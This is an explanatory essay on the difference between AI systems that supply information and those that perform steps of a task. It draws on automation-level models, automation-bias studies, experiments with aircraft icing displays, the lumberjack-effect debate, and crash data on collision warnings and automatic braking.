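# AI decision aids and AI tools: supplying information or performing part of the task

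## What it means to supply information or to perform part of a task

An AI decision aid gives a person information for a decision but leaves every step of judgment to that person. A task-performing tool carries out a step that the person would otherwise have done. For example, a traffic map is a decision aid to a driver who picks her own route, while navigation software that picks the route has done the planning for her, even though she still steers. Banks, hospitals, employers, courts and armies now use both kinds of system, along with many that fall between them, such as systems that produce scores, rankings, summaries or recommendations. Engineers were already debating the difference in the 1970s in connection with remotely controlled submarines. The difference matters because who does each step affects where errors go unnoticed, and because the person responsible for a decision may not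 have done the step that went wrong.

The word "tool" does not reliably distinguish supplying information from performing part of a task, because writers use it in nearly opposite ways. Dron, in *Just a metatool?*, defines a tool as something that an intelligent agent uses to act on something else, and argues that generative AI does not qualify. *Decision Making with AI* (2022), teaching material from the French computing institute Inria, uses "AI tool" for a system that decides which exercise a language student should do next. Another version of the same lesson, *Making decision with AI*, drops the word and classifies systems by their role in the decision. In decision support a person decides with the help of analysis, in decision augmentation the system recommends one or more options, and in decision automation the system decides. This classification is more useful, but it covers only the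 final decision and leaves out much of the work that comes before it.

### Four stages and ten levels

The standard account of what automation can do comes from research on human operators and machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide its functions into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate each to a different degree.

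A woman with type 1 diabetes no longer makes insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so she has to manage her blood sugar in four steps, each of which she or a machine can do. To gather information, she can prick her finger or wear a sensor that sends a reading every few minutes. To analyze the readings, she can look at them, remember what she had for lunch and judge where her blood sugar is heading, or software can compute a forecast. She can then choose a dose herself or follow one suggested on a screen, such as "four units". Finally, she can inject the insulin or a pump can deliver it. Her clinic could give her the sensor alone, add the forecast, add the suggested dose as well, or automate all four steps, with the same sensor in each case.

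An older scale ranks automation by how much the machine does. Its ten levels come from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of underwater vehicles and manipulators that ran partly by themselves under a distant human supervisor. In the wording that later became standard, the computer offers no help at level 1, lists the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and then informs the person always (7), on request (8), or only when its own rules call for it (9). At level 10 it acts without regard to the person. For the woman with diabetes, level 4 is the suggested dose on the screen, level 5 is a pump that waits for her to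 press a button, and level 6 is a pump that delivers after a minute unless she presses stop.

Most of this list concerns choosing and acting, so on its own it poorly describes a system that gathers and analyses everything but chooses nothing. It works better when applied within each of the four stages, so that the stage identifies the part of the job and the level shows how much of that part the machine does. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that completes by itself an action the user has chosen (level 10) but only suggests what the user might conclude from the data (level 4). *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) similarly advises designers of medical systems to choose the type of automation separately for each activity.

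### Dividing the task

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) distinguish automated monitoring, which provides only information, "albeit curated information", from automated action, which provides directives. But curating information is also work, since gathering and analysing information are themselves parts of a task, and often the larger parts.

Whether a device supplies information or performs part of a task therefore depends on how one divides the task. The software that forecasts the diabetic woman's blood sugar supplies her with information if her task is to decide on a dose, but it does the whole task if her task is to work out where her blood sugar is going. The question has no answer for the device as a whole until someone names the step, and then it is usually easy to answer.

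Describing software as support can obscure the judgments it makes. One example in the *Survey*, from education, is software that does all the data analysis needed to find students who need assistance, which frees the teacher to think about why they need it and what help to give. But deciding who needs help is also a judgment, and a struggling student the software does not identify may get no attention from anyone. The *Survey* criticizes designers for tending to automate the whole analysis and leave users only to agree or disagree, although the usual advice is to first work out which parts of the task need automating.

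Authority over a task can also be separate from the work of doing it. For example, a manager can keep full authority over a report even if she wrote none of it. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) treats authority and work as separate dimensions. One is whether the AI substitutes for a person's effort, as when it writes an email, or complements it, as when it changes the tone of an email the person wrote. The other is whether the person or the AI has the right to decide.

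The form of an output also does little to determine whether a tool supplies information or performs part of a task. ICO's *Definitions*, guidance from the British data-protection regulator, lists three main types: a prediction (this customer will not default), a recommendation (you would like this article) and a classification (this email is spam). Only a recommendation names what to do, and experiments with pilots provide direct evidence on whether that affects errors. But a spam label, which only describes a message, can cause it to be moved out of the user's sight without human involvement, while a recommended article stays unopened until someone clicks on it.

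Three practical questions help, so long as one asks them about a single step and not about the system as a whole.

Whether an AI tool supplies information or performs part of a task depends on whether the person using it still does that part, regardless of what they could do or what their job description lists. A loan officer who reads an applicant's accounts and then looks at a credit score is still assessing the applicant. One who reads only the score has left the assessment to the software, even if they are free to disagree with it.

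One test is whether the step would still get done if the system were removed. If an officer would carry on assessing applications, more slowly and perhaps less well, the system was helping him. If applications would pile up because nobody has the time or training to assess them, the system was doing the assessing. This is a good way to find steps that staff stopped doing years ago without anyone recording the change.

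Every source of information omits something, and it matters whether the user can tell what is missing. A glucose sensor does not record what its wearer ate for lunch, but she knows what she ate and can allow for it. The reader of a summary, a shortlist or a set of alerts usually cannot tell which omitted items would have changed her mind, and she cannot use her own judgment on cases she never sees.

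The answers will sometimes disagree. The glucose sensor performs the step of gathering data, because there would be no continuous readings without it, but its omissions are plain to its user. This disagreement is acceptable because the sensor performs one step and aids the steps that follow.

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that systems meant to support human decisions often automate them by accident because of the order in which the work happens. In the common design, the software analyses the case, recommends an answer and adds an explanation to justify it. The person starts from that answer and reasons backwards to whether she can accept it. Because the software has already done the analysis, her role is reduced to that of a supervisor.

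One popular fix is to have the user record her own judgment before she sees the machine's. Holmberg and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the two analyses remain separate. The user is now anchored to her first guess and still has to make sense of the output afterward. They are more hopeful about software that only asks people questions about their own reasoning. They also discuss systems that lay out evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending any, but note that the software still produces the evidence without the user. They accept that extensive automation may be right where stakes are low or time is short.

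This short position paper reports no new experiment, and the evidence on whether people disengage is mixed. The *Survey* found that studies of systems at the same level (level 4) disagreed about whether experts in a field defer too much to the machine. Neither limitation undermines the central claim that software that makes a recommendation has already performed an analysis, whether or not the person then does her own.

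### What the division does to errors

Suppose a person checking cases for some problem misses 10% of the real ones, and a machine doing the same job misses 8%. Their errors are independent, so the cases the machine misses are no harder for the person than any others. How many real cases go undetected depends on how the organisation combines their work.

Suppose a person misses 10% of real cases and a machine independently misses 8%. If either can raise the flag, a case is missed only when both miss it, which happens 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% of the time. If instead the machine screens cases first and the person sees only what it passes on, both have to catch a case. The machine passes on 92% of the real cases and the person spots 90% of those, or 82.8% of the total. The pair therefore misses 17.2%, which is more than either would miss alone. If the machine does the work and a reviewer catches half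 of its misses, 4% of real cases are still missed.

The pattern is reversed for false alarms. Suppose the person wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases and the machine 8%, and the reviewer corrects half of the machine's mistakes of either kind and adds none.

| Arrangement | Real cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 10% | 10% |
| Machine alone | 8% | 8% |
| Either can raise the flag | 0.8% | 17.2% |
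| Person sees only what the machine passes on | 17.2% | 0.8% |
| Machine does the work, reviewer corrects half its errors | 4% | 4% |

Some offices use the machine as a filter, even though this arrangement misses the most real cases, because harmless cases usually far outnumber real ones. Among 100,000 cases of which 1,000 are real, letting either the person or the machine raise a flag misses only 8 real cases but produces about 17,000 false alarms. Using the machine as a filter misses 172 real cases and produces about 800 false alarms. An office with a small staff may feel that it has to use the filter to keep the number of false alarms manageable.

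All of this assumed independence, and real errors are rarely independent. What counts in the first arrangement is how often the person misses the very cases that the machine missed. If that is half the time and not one time in ten, the share of real cases lost rises from 0.8% to 4%, and the pair does no better than the machine with its reviewer. If the person misses all of them, the share is 8% and she adds nothing. (The filter does slightly better when errors overlap, since the two parties lose some of the same cases. With the person missing half of the machine's misses, and 10% overall, the loss falls from 17.2% to 14%.)

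One cause of overlap is shared evidence. A doctor and a program that look at the same blurred image will tend to fail on it together. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a mathematical model around this. Write H for what the person knows, A for the AI's signal, and v for the amount by which a piece of information, put to its best use, lowers the expected cost of error. The worth of the AI to this person is then

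v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H),

the value of having both minus the value of what she already had. A very accurate system can score close to zero here if it only repeats what she knows.

She may also fail to notice the repetition. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect. The person treats the AI's agreement as fresh evidence when both relied on the same test result, and so counts that result twice. In their model, the realised benefit of AI assistance is v(A | H) minus a penalty for such misuse, so assistance makes her decisions worse when the penalty is larger than v(A | H). With little overlap, even people who neglect correlation gain from the AI. With moderate overlap, a weak AI does harm and only a strong one helps. With a lot of overlap, the assisted person is never the best option, so the choice is between the person alone and the machine alone. The model identifies conditions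 under which assistance would hurt, but not how often they occur in a hospital.

The other cause is that people behave differently when a machine is present. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People make omission errors when they fail to notice a problem because the system did not detect it, and commission errors when they follow a wrong directive from the system.

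In the best-known early experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999) compared people flying a simulator with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very but not perfectly reliable, and the people without it did better. The participants were 80 student volunteers (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000), so the result does not transfer directly to trained crews.

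*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that alerts prescribers to dangerous orders. Prescribing errors fell by 58.8% when the software was correct and rose by 86.6% when it was incorrect. When it failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no software. That last figure would be zero if people caught errors independently of the software, but the missing alerts made them worse at catching mistakes.

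Commission errors also occur in clinics. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-tracing readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the bias is reportedly strongest when a machine calls a case normal. The paper adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has usually been right, when they are doing several things at once and when their shift is ending. People may therefore check a more reliable machine less carefully.

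Microsoft's *A Sports Analogy for Understanding Different Ways to Use AI* describes an experiment in which people searched with a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants. They worked about twice as fast on routine tasks with comparable accuracy, but mostly did not notice when the model gave a wrong number. Highlighting the parts of the answer where the model had low confidence greatly reduced this problem.

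### The human in the loop

People usually respond to worries about machine error by promising a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an output before it takes effect. ICO uses the phrase a little more broadly, for a process in which the model produces an output, a person considers it together with other information, and the person then decides. The other information matters because a person who has only the output can approve it or hold it up, but has little basis for disagreeing with it. Independent review also requires the reviewer to examine the grounds for the output herself, closely enough to be able to reach a different conclusion. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that without such review, people end up rubber-stamping decisions for which they lack "the time, context or skills".

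Wilson and colleagues think the phrase "in the loop" is harmful. A robot's control system has a real loop, in which sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back to the machinery. A decision about a loan or a diagnosis has no such return path. They argue that people instead understand the phrase in its everyday sense, in which a colleague keeps you informed without expecting you to act. An organisation can therefore claim human control while doing little more than keeping someone informed, which they call "humanwashing". They cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains.

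An average over many designs does not show that any particular design fails, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the human is a safeguard. They need to measure the reviewer's catch rate, which was assumed to be one half in the arithmetic above. If the reviewer catches only one miss in ten, 7.2% of real cases are lost, barely fewer than the 8% lost with no reviewer.

### Responsibility

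When an error gets through, responsibility for it can mean several things. Causal responsibility concerns whose act or omission contributed to the outcome. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame for it. Legal responsibility concerns who has to answer for it under the law, for instance by paying compensation or losing a licence. These often fall on different parties. If a faulty forecast leads an insulin pump to deliver too much insulin, the forecast is among the causes, but few people would blame it. The engineer who wrote the forecasting software may have taken all reasonable care, and the manufacturer may still have to pay, since the law sometimes imposes liability without fault.

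A person is usually to blame for an act only if she knew what she was doing, or was in a position to know, and could have done otherwise. These conditions of knowledge and control go back at least to Aristotle, who held that ignorance and force make an act involuntary. Handing one step of a task to a machine can leave the person who does the rest without the necessary knowledge or control.

Responsibility shifts most completely when the machine is a filter. The person who reviews the remaining cases did not know about the ones the machine dropped and could not have retrieved them, so it makes little sense to blame her for their loss. The people who set the threshold, or who decided that nobody would look at the discarded cases, are better candidates for blame because they could have estimated in advance how many real cases would be lost.

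The reviewer is a harder case. She sees the output and has the formal power to reject it, but if she has twenty seconds and no access to the file, she has too little knowledge or control to be useful. If she had the file and the time but never opened it, she is responsible for her own ignorance, and it excuses her much less. Automation bias lies between these cases because the reviewer could have resisted it, but her employer could have foreseen that many reviewers would not.

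People also have reasons to welcome the confusion. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* notes that human decision-makers may follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. Green, whose 2022 study of government algorithms Wilson and colleagues quote, argues that policies requiring human oversight also let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. The ICO holds that there should be no loss of accountability when an AI system helps to make a decision or makes it alone, and that those accountable for the system owe the person affected the explanation that a human decision-maker would have given. This does not settle which of an organisation's staff, if any, deserves the blame, and the legal tests for clinical software, credit scores and hiring each draw the line in a different place.

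## Aircraft icing: a display that describes the problem and one that says what to do

If enough ice builds up on an aircraft, a wing or the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back) can stall, suddenly losing much of its lift. The right recovery depends on which one has stalled. If the wing has stalled, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. If the tailplane has stalled, the nose drops on its own, and she has to pull back on the controls and retract the flaps, the panels that extend from the wing for landing. The two recoveries are nearly opposite, so the one for a wing stall can make a tailplane stall worse.

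Pilots often have trouble telling where the ice is. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a research programme, mostly paid for by NASA, to build a system that could tell them. In the researchers' survey of regional airline pilots, 93% of the 386 who replied said they relied mainly on looking. But pilots cannot always see the tailplane, and they have no reason to look for ice they do not suspect. The instruments of the time mostly detected the ice itself and not its effect on the aircraft. The flight recorder of an airliner that crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994 had logged 96 different measurements, which helped investigators find the cause, but the crew had no such information during the flight.

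The planned system would look for changes in how the aircraft handled and help the pilot at each step of her response. A strip across her field of view would draw her attention, a status display would show her where the ice was, and a command display would recommend what to do. Software could also limit the controls to keep her from stalling the aircraft. These steps match the four stages of automation fairly closely. The designers had to decide whether to stop at the diagnosis and leave the response to the crew, or to recommend a response as well.

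### What happened to the pilots

Sarter, one of Bragg's co-authors, and Schroeder compared the two displays in an experiment published in 2001. They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine: one with no aid, one with the status display and one with the command display. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches to a runway in a simulator that moved and reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe or the controls. Eight approaches involved ice on the wing, eight ice on the tailplane and four no ice. Sarter and Schroeder also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice set in and whether the autopilot was on. The aids were right 70% of the time.

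Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% of the time when the aid was right, and 89% of the time when it was wrong. Both displays therefore helped when they were right but were worse than no display when they were wrong.

Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information hurt performance more when it came from the command display, although these percentages pool the two displays and so do not show how much more. They also found that it hurt performance more when the icing condition was unfamiliar. They concluded that a status display may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

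On these figures, an aid that is right 70% of the time is worse than nothing. If the percentages apply evenly across the approaches, pilots with an aid would stall

0.70 × 18.08% + 0.30 × 88.89% = 39.3%

of the time, compared with 30% for pilots who had none. The aid breaks even when it is right with probability r, where

r = (88.89 − 30.00) / (88.89 − 18.08) = 0.83,

or about five times in six. The true threshold could be higher, because pilots might check a more reliable aid less carefully and so handle each of its remaining errors worse than these pilots did.

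The status display could do harm even though it left the action to the pilot, because diagnosis is also part of her task. A pilot who believes the ice is on her tailplane when it is on her wing will carry out the wrong recovery, even if she reasons perfectly from that belief.

The command display may have been worse still because an instruction is harder to check than a diagnosis. The simulator shook the airframe or the controls, and a pilot could compare what she felt with a display that showed ice on the tail. If the display told her to retract the flaps, she would have to work out which diagnosis the instruction implied and then whether it fitted the shaking, all during an approach. The stall figures are consistent with this explanation, but they do not test it.

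### The exception for urgent problems

Bragg and colleagues think a command display may be better when a pilot has to respond immediately, for example to a stall, even though she will sometimes take the wrong action. They prefer a status display when she has more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

The difficulty is that a stall close to the ground is urgent and a wrong response to it is also very severe, so the advice points both ways. Deciding between the displays then requires numbers. Let p be the probability that the aid is wrong, g the number of stalls per hundred that a command display prevents, compared with a status display, when both are right, and c the number that it adds when both are wrong. The command display is better only if

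(1 − p) × g > p × c.

Suppose that it prevents five more stalls per hundred when right, because pilots react sooner, and causes 20 more when wrong. It is then worth having only if the aid is right more than 80% of the time. If reacting sooner prevented 20 stalls, it would be worth having whenever the aid was right more than half the time. (This compares the two displays only with each other. Both could still be worse than no display.)

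The display also affects how much we can blame the pilot. US aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, whichever display she has. Her moral responsibility is less clear. If she follows a wrong command at night about a tailplane she cannot see, she has control of the aircraft but may have no good way of knowing that the command is wrong. Bragg and colleagues' design included another display that continuously showed how reliable the system was. That would give her some of the missing knowledge, so we would have more reason to hold her responsible for trusting the system when it was performing badly.

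### Eighteen experiments and the lumberjack

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a similar comparison by other researchers, in which pilots did a flying task by hand, with partial automation or with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified a target, and the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. Under full automation, the computer made that decision too. Pilots made smaller tracking errors with either kind of automation than by hand, but they responded more slowly on a monitoring task under full automation than under partial automation.

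In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch and three colleagues examined whether this pattern was general. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). They defined a system as having a higher degree of automation if it does more of a given stage or takes over a later one. They expected a trade-off called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with software that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. The more of the work the software does, the better the surgeons should perform while it is working, and the worse they should perform when it fails.

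Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects in a form that could be combined, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with unaided work at zero. They then ranked the same conditions by how well people performed, and counted two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. To compare the two rankings they used Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The usual formula when there are ties is

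τ = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)),

where N is the number of pairs of conditions, C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, D is the number that they put in opposite orders, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking. Suppose that an experiment has three conditions, and that people do significantly better with the most automated one than with the other two, which do not differ. Two of the three pairs are then in the same order and one is tied on performance, so τ = 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82.

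While the automation worked, performance improved with the degree of automation (average tau +.51 across 16 experiments). After it broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, performance was worse the more automation they had been using (−.34 across nine experiments). People's awareness of what was going on also tended to decline with more automation (−.29), although four of the 11 experiments that measured this found no effect and two found the opposite.

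Tau measures the order of the conditions, not the size of the differences between them. A display that prevents one error in a hundred and one that prevents fifty can both score +1, and an experiment too small to detect a real effect scores zero. A designer can therefore use the averages to see which way performance is likely to move, but not to judge whether the loss after a breakdown outweighs the gain before it.

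The best-known result concerns the step from analysing a situation to choosing an action, which is also the step from a status display to a command display. Six of the 18 experiments varied automation across that boundary. For these, Onnasch and colleagues report +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown. They conclude that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out the action.

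The −.90 is based on much less evidence than this suggests. The six experiments were Sarter and Schroeder's, Crocoll and Coury's comparison of status information with recommendations (1990), Rovira and colleagues' study of decisions made with an automated aid (2007), Cummings and Mitchell's study of people supervising several drones (2007), and two by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (published in 2011 and 2012). The values for each experiment were as follows.

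| Experiment | While the aid worked | After it broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury | +.71 | no figure |
| Sarter and Schroeder | +1.00 | no figure |
| Rovira and colleagues | +.84 | no figure |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | no figure |
| Reichenbach and colleagues (2011) | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Manzey and colleagues (2012) | +.91 | −.82 |

Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The −.90 is the average of those two, both of which came from one group of researchers, and two members of that group also wrote the meta-analysis. That doesn't make the result wrong, but it is a thin basis for a general rule about where to stop automating. (The six routine values average +.74 and not the published +.68. The difference does not matter much here.)

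Sarter and Schroeder have no figure in the last column because they studied wrong recommendations, not breakdowns. When an aid breaks down, the person has to manage without it, but she may not notice when an aid that is still running is wrong. An insulin pump that stops and sounds an alarm, for example, alerts its owner to the problem, while she may not realize that a running pump is delivering the wrong dose. Onnasch and colleagues counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness of the situation, which is a separate measure, so the −.90 is not a direct measure of the effect of wrong recommendations.

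### The objection from the nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The four experiments showed little sign of the expected pattern. Sarter and Schroeder's airline pilots did better with more automation while it worked. In another experiment, with air traffic controllers, more automation had no effect on anything measured. The military personnel did worse with more automation even when nothing had failed. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the model may make useful predictions about simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but they doubt that it applies to complex work done by experts.

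*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed crews in a simulator that reproduces the work of a real nuclear power plant control room. The crews worked through procedures with a computer system that did none of the work in one condition and increasing amounts of it in three others. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures or reduce their workload. Their awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts.

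*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a talk by the same two researchers, adds an earlier experiment with automated procedures at a simulator run by the French electricity company EDF. Automation made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on how people handled failures. But most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, they worked alone rather than in a crew as in a real control room, and they did not have to use the procedure system. The talk also mentions a 2009 study in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers looked for moments when operators had lost track of what was happening, and did not find the decline in performance they had expected.

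Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment with licensed crews did not properly test the model. Their most important objection is that the failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close, while the computer system that guided the crew kept working. A working system that helps people deal with faults might well improve how they handle them, and more of that help might improve it further. To test the lumberjack effect, the computer system would have had to disappear or suggest a wrong step.

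They also objected to how the experiment measured awareness. The questionnaire asked operators which of the plant's measurements were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare performance before and after a failure. With eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a difference.

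Finally, Wickens and colleagues think that Jamieson and Skraaning should have given more weight to what the operators reported. As automation increased, operators rated their cooperation with the computer system as worse and said they had more trouble staying in touch with the work. The 2018 talk lists both results as support for the lumberjack model. Ratings are weaker evidence than performance, but these came from experts describing the problem the model is about. They are hard to reconcile with the claim that the experiment gives the model no support.

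Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and did not soften their conclusion.

The objection about the valve depends on what me­thodologists count as a failure.

The meta-analysis counted only complete breakdowns when it measured performance after a failure, whereas the reply also counts wrong suggestions. It can also be hard to separate an aid from the equipment around it. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The software worked as designed, but few people would say the automation as a whole was working.

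Even so, Wickens and colleagues are right that a study of crews whose computer system never misled them cannot show what happens when a system does mislead its crew. The complaint about sample size also applies to the meta-analysis, which included small experiments and treated every non-significant difference as a tie. Wickens and colleagues themselves say it is still an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex systems in real workplaces.

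The icing result does not depend on the answer to that question. Sarter and Schroeder tested professional pilots with an aid that itself gave wrong information, and compared them with an unaided group, so their finding that a wrong aid can be much worse than none is fairly secure for the conditions they tested. Their further finding, that a wrong command harms performance more than a wrong description, is based on nine pilots in each group and an aid that failed far more often than an airline would tolerate. It is a good reason to test a recommendation separately from the diagnosis behind it, but it does not show how much more harm a wrong command would do in other kinds of work.

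None of these experiments used a current AI system. The pilots saw either a diagnosis or a command, whereas a language model often gives both, with reasons, in the same answer. The reasons might help a user notice a mistake, or they might make a wrong recommendation more convincing. We cannot tell which from the icing experiment.

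## Driving: a car that warns, a car that brakes and a car that steers

A modern car can use the same measurements in three ways. Suppose its radar detects a stopped car 30 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 10 metres a second, so the cars would collide in three seconds. Forward collision warning sounds a chime and leaves the driver to respond. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver has not done enough. Adaptive cruise control uses the distance continuously, slowing down and speeding up the car to hold a set gap. Lane systems also come in three kinds, which use a camera to track the painted lines. One buzzes when the car drifts over a line, another nudges the car back, and a third steers continuously to keep it in the middle of the lane.

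A collision warning alerts the driver to a problem, as the status display did for the pilots, while automatic braking also chooses the response and carries it out. Carmakers have sold both, so researchers can compare them across millions of vehicles on real roads.

### Crashes with a warning and crashes with brakes

The early figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared crashes in 22 states between cars with these systems and cars of the same models whose buyers had not chosen them. Cars with a warning alone ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often, and cars with a warning and automatic braking 50% less often. (IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) first put the effect of braking at about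 40%. The figure rose when another carmaker supplied its data and some states added a year of crashes.)

Cicchino also studied a low-speed system on two Volvo models that braked without warning the driver first. These cars had 43% fewer such crashes than other luxury cars, a bigger reduction than the warning achieved. This comparison is less reliable than the one for the warning, because Volvo owners may drive differently from owners of other luxury cars.

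Aukema, Berman and colleagues, in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, repeated the comparison with data on 47 million vehicles. They did not know how far each car had travelled, so they used the number of times other drivers hit it from behind as a stand-in for how much it was on the road. If S is the number of times a group of cars ran into the vehicle ahead, and C is the number of times someone ran into them, the reduction is

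1 − (S/C with the system) ÷ (S/C without it),

after adjusting for things like the driver's age and the weather. It came to 16% for a warning alone and 49% for a warning with braking. Adding the brakes therefore removed about 1 − 0.51/0.84 = 39% of the crashes that a warning alone would have left.

The newest large study is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, also produced the study by Aukema and colleagues. The new study used data on 98 million vehicles and found that automatic braking with a warning cut these crashes by 49.1%, and those causing moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%. Carmakers have an interest in such results, but the insurers' institute had already reached nearly the same figure by a different method. PARTS did not analyse cars with only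 a warning, because few newer models have the warning without automatic braking, so the direct comparison between the two still relies on older cars.

Cicchino found that other drivers ran into cars with a warning and automatic braking 20% more often than into cars with neither, perhaps because a sudden stop leaves the driver behind less time to react. They ran into cars with only a warning 13% less often. If these findings are right, C is a poor stand-in for time on the road, because the system changes C. Correcting the figures from Aukema and colleagues with Cicchino's lowers the effect of braking to 1 − 0.51 × 1.20 = 39%, and raises that of the warning to 1 − 0.84 × 0.87 = 27%.

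Counting the times a car is hit from behind also changes the comparison. Suppose that cars with neither system hit another car from behind 100 times and are hit from behind 100 times. On Cicchino's figures, cars with a warning alone would have 73 + 87 = 160 crashes and cars with a warning and automatic braking would have 50 + 120 = 170, so the advantage of braking disappears. I would not rely much on this sum, because it is hard to see why a chime should protect a car from the driver behind it, and people who pay extra for a warning may simply be careful drivers. The extra collisions should also become rarer as more of the cars behind have automatic brakes. The evidence that braking works better than a warning alone is strong for the crashes the system is designed to prevent, but less clear for rear-end crashes as a whole.

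### Why performing the step works here

A driver needs time to respond to a warning, and often has very little. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 mph towards a stationary one 60 metres away. If the car automatically brakes hard at once, it stops in about 46 metres. If it only sounds a chime and the driver takes a second and a half to react, she travels 40 metres before braking and hits the other car at about 45 mph. Real systems usually wait longer before braking, to avoid stopping unnecessarily, but once triggered they brake with almost no delay.

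Also, the right response for a driver closing fast on a stopped car is almost always to brake, whereas the pilots in the icing experiment had to choose between two opposite recoveries. Swerving is sometimes better, but braking is rarely disastrous, so a system that can only brake can do a lot of good.

The third reason is that automatic braking has a narrow function. It takes over for a few seconds and leaves everything else to the driver, so she keeps watching the road and steering. If it fails to act, she is in roughly the same position as she would have been without it. A crash happens only if both she and the car miss the danger. Trusting the brakes might still make her less attentive, but the crash figures come from ordinary driving, so they already include any such effect.

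The benefit is smaller where the task is harder for the machine. Aukema and colleagues found a reduction of 50% on straight roads but 34% on curves, where the sensors may be less able to detect the car ahead. The reduction was also 34% for drivers aged 75 and over. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a follow-up on the larger set of data, found that cars with automatic braking made up an unusually large share of rear-end crashes on curves, on wintry roads and among older drivers. It did not measure effectiveness, but its findings suggest the same weaknesses. Even a 34% reduction is about twice what the warning achieved across all roads. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) also found that the technology had improved, with a reduction of 46% for cars from 2015–2017 and 52% for those from 2021–2023.

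Lane systems show a much fainter version of the pattern. The relevant crashes are those in which a single car leaves the road.

| Crash type and study | Warning alone | Warning with automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, Cicchino | 27% fewer | 50% fewer |
| Rear-end, Aukema and colleagues | 16% fewer | 49% fewer |
| Leaving the road, Aukema and colleagues | 3% fewer (could be zero) | 8% fewer |
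| Leaving the road, PARTS (2025) | 2% fewer (could be zero) | 5% fewer |

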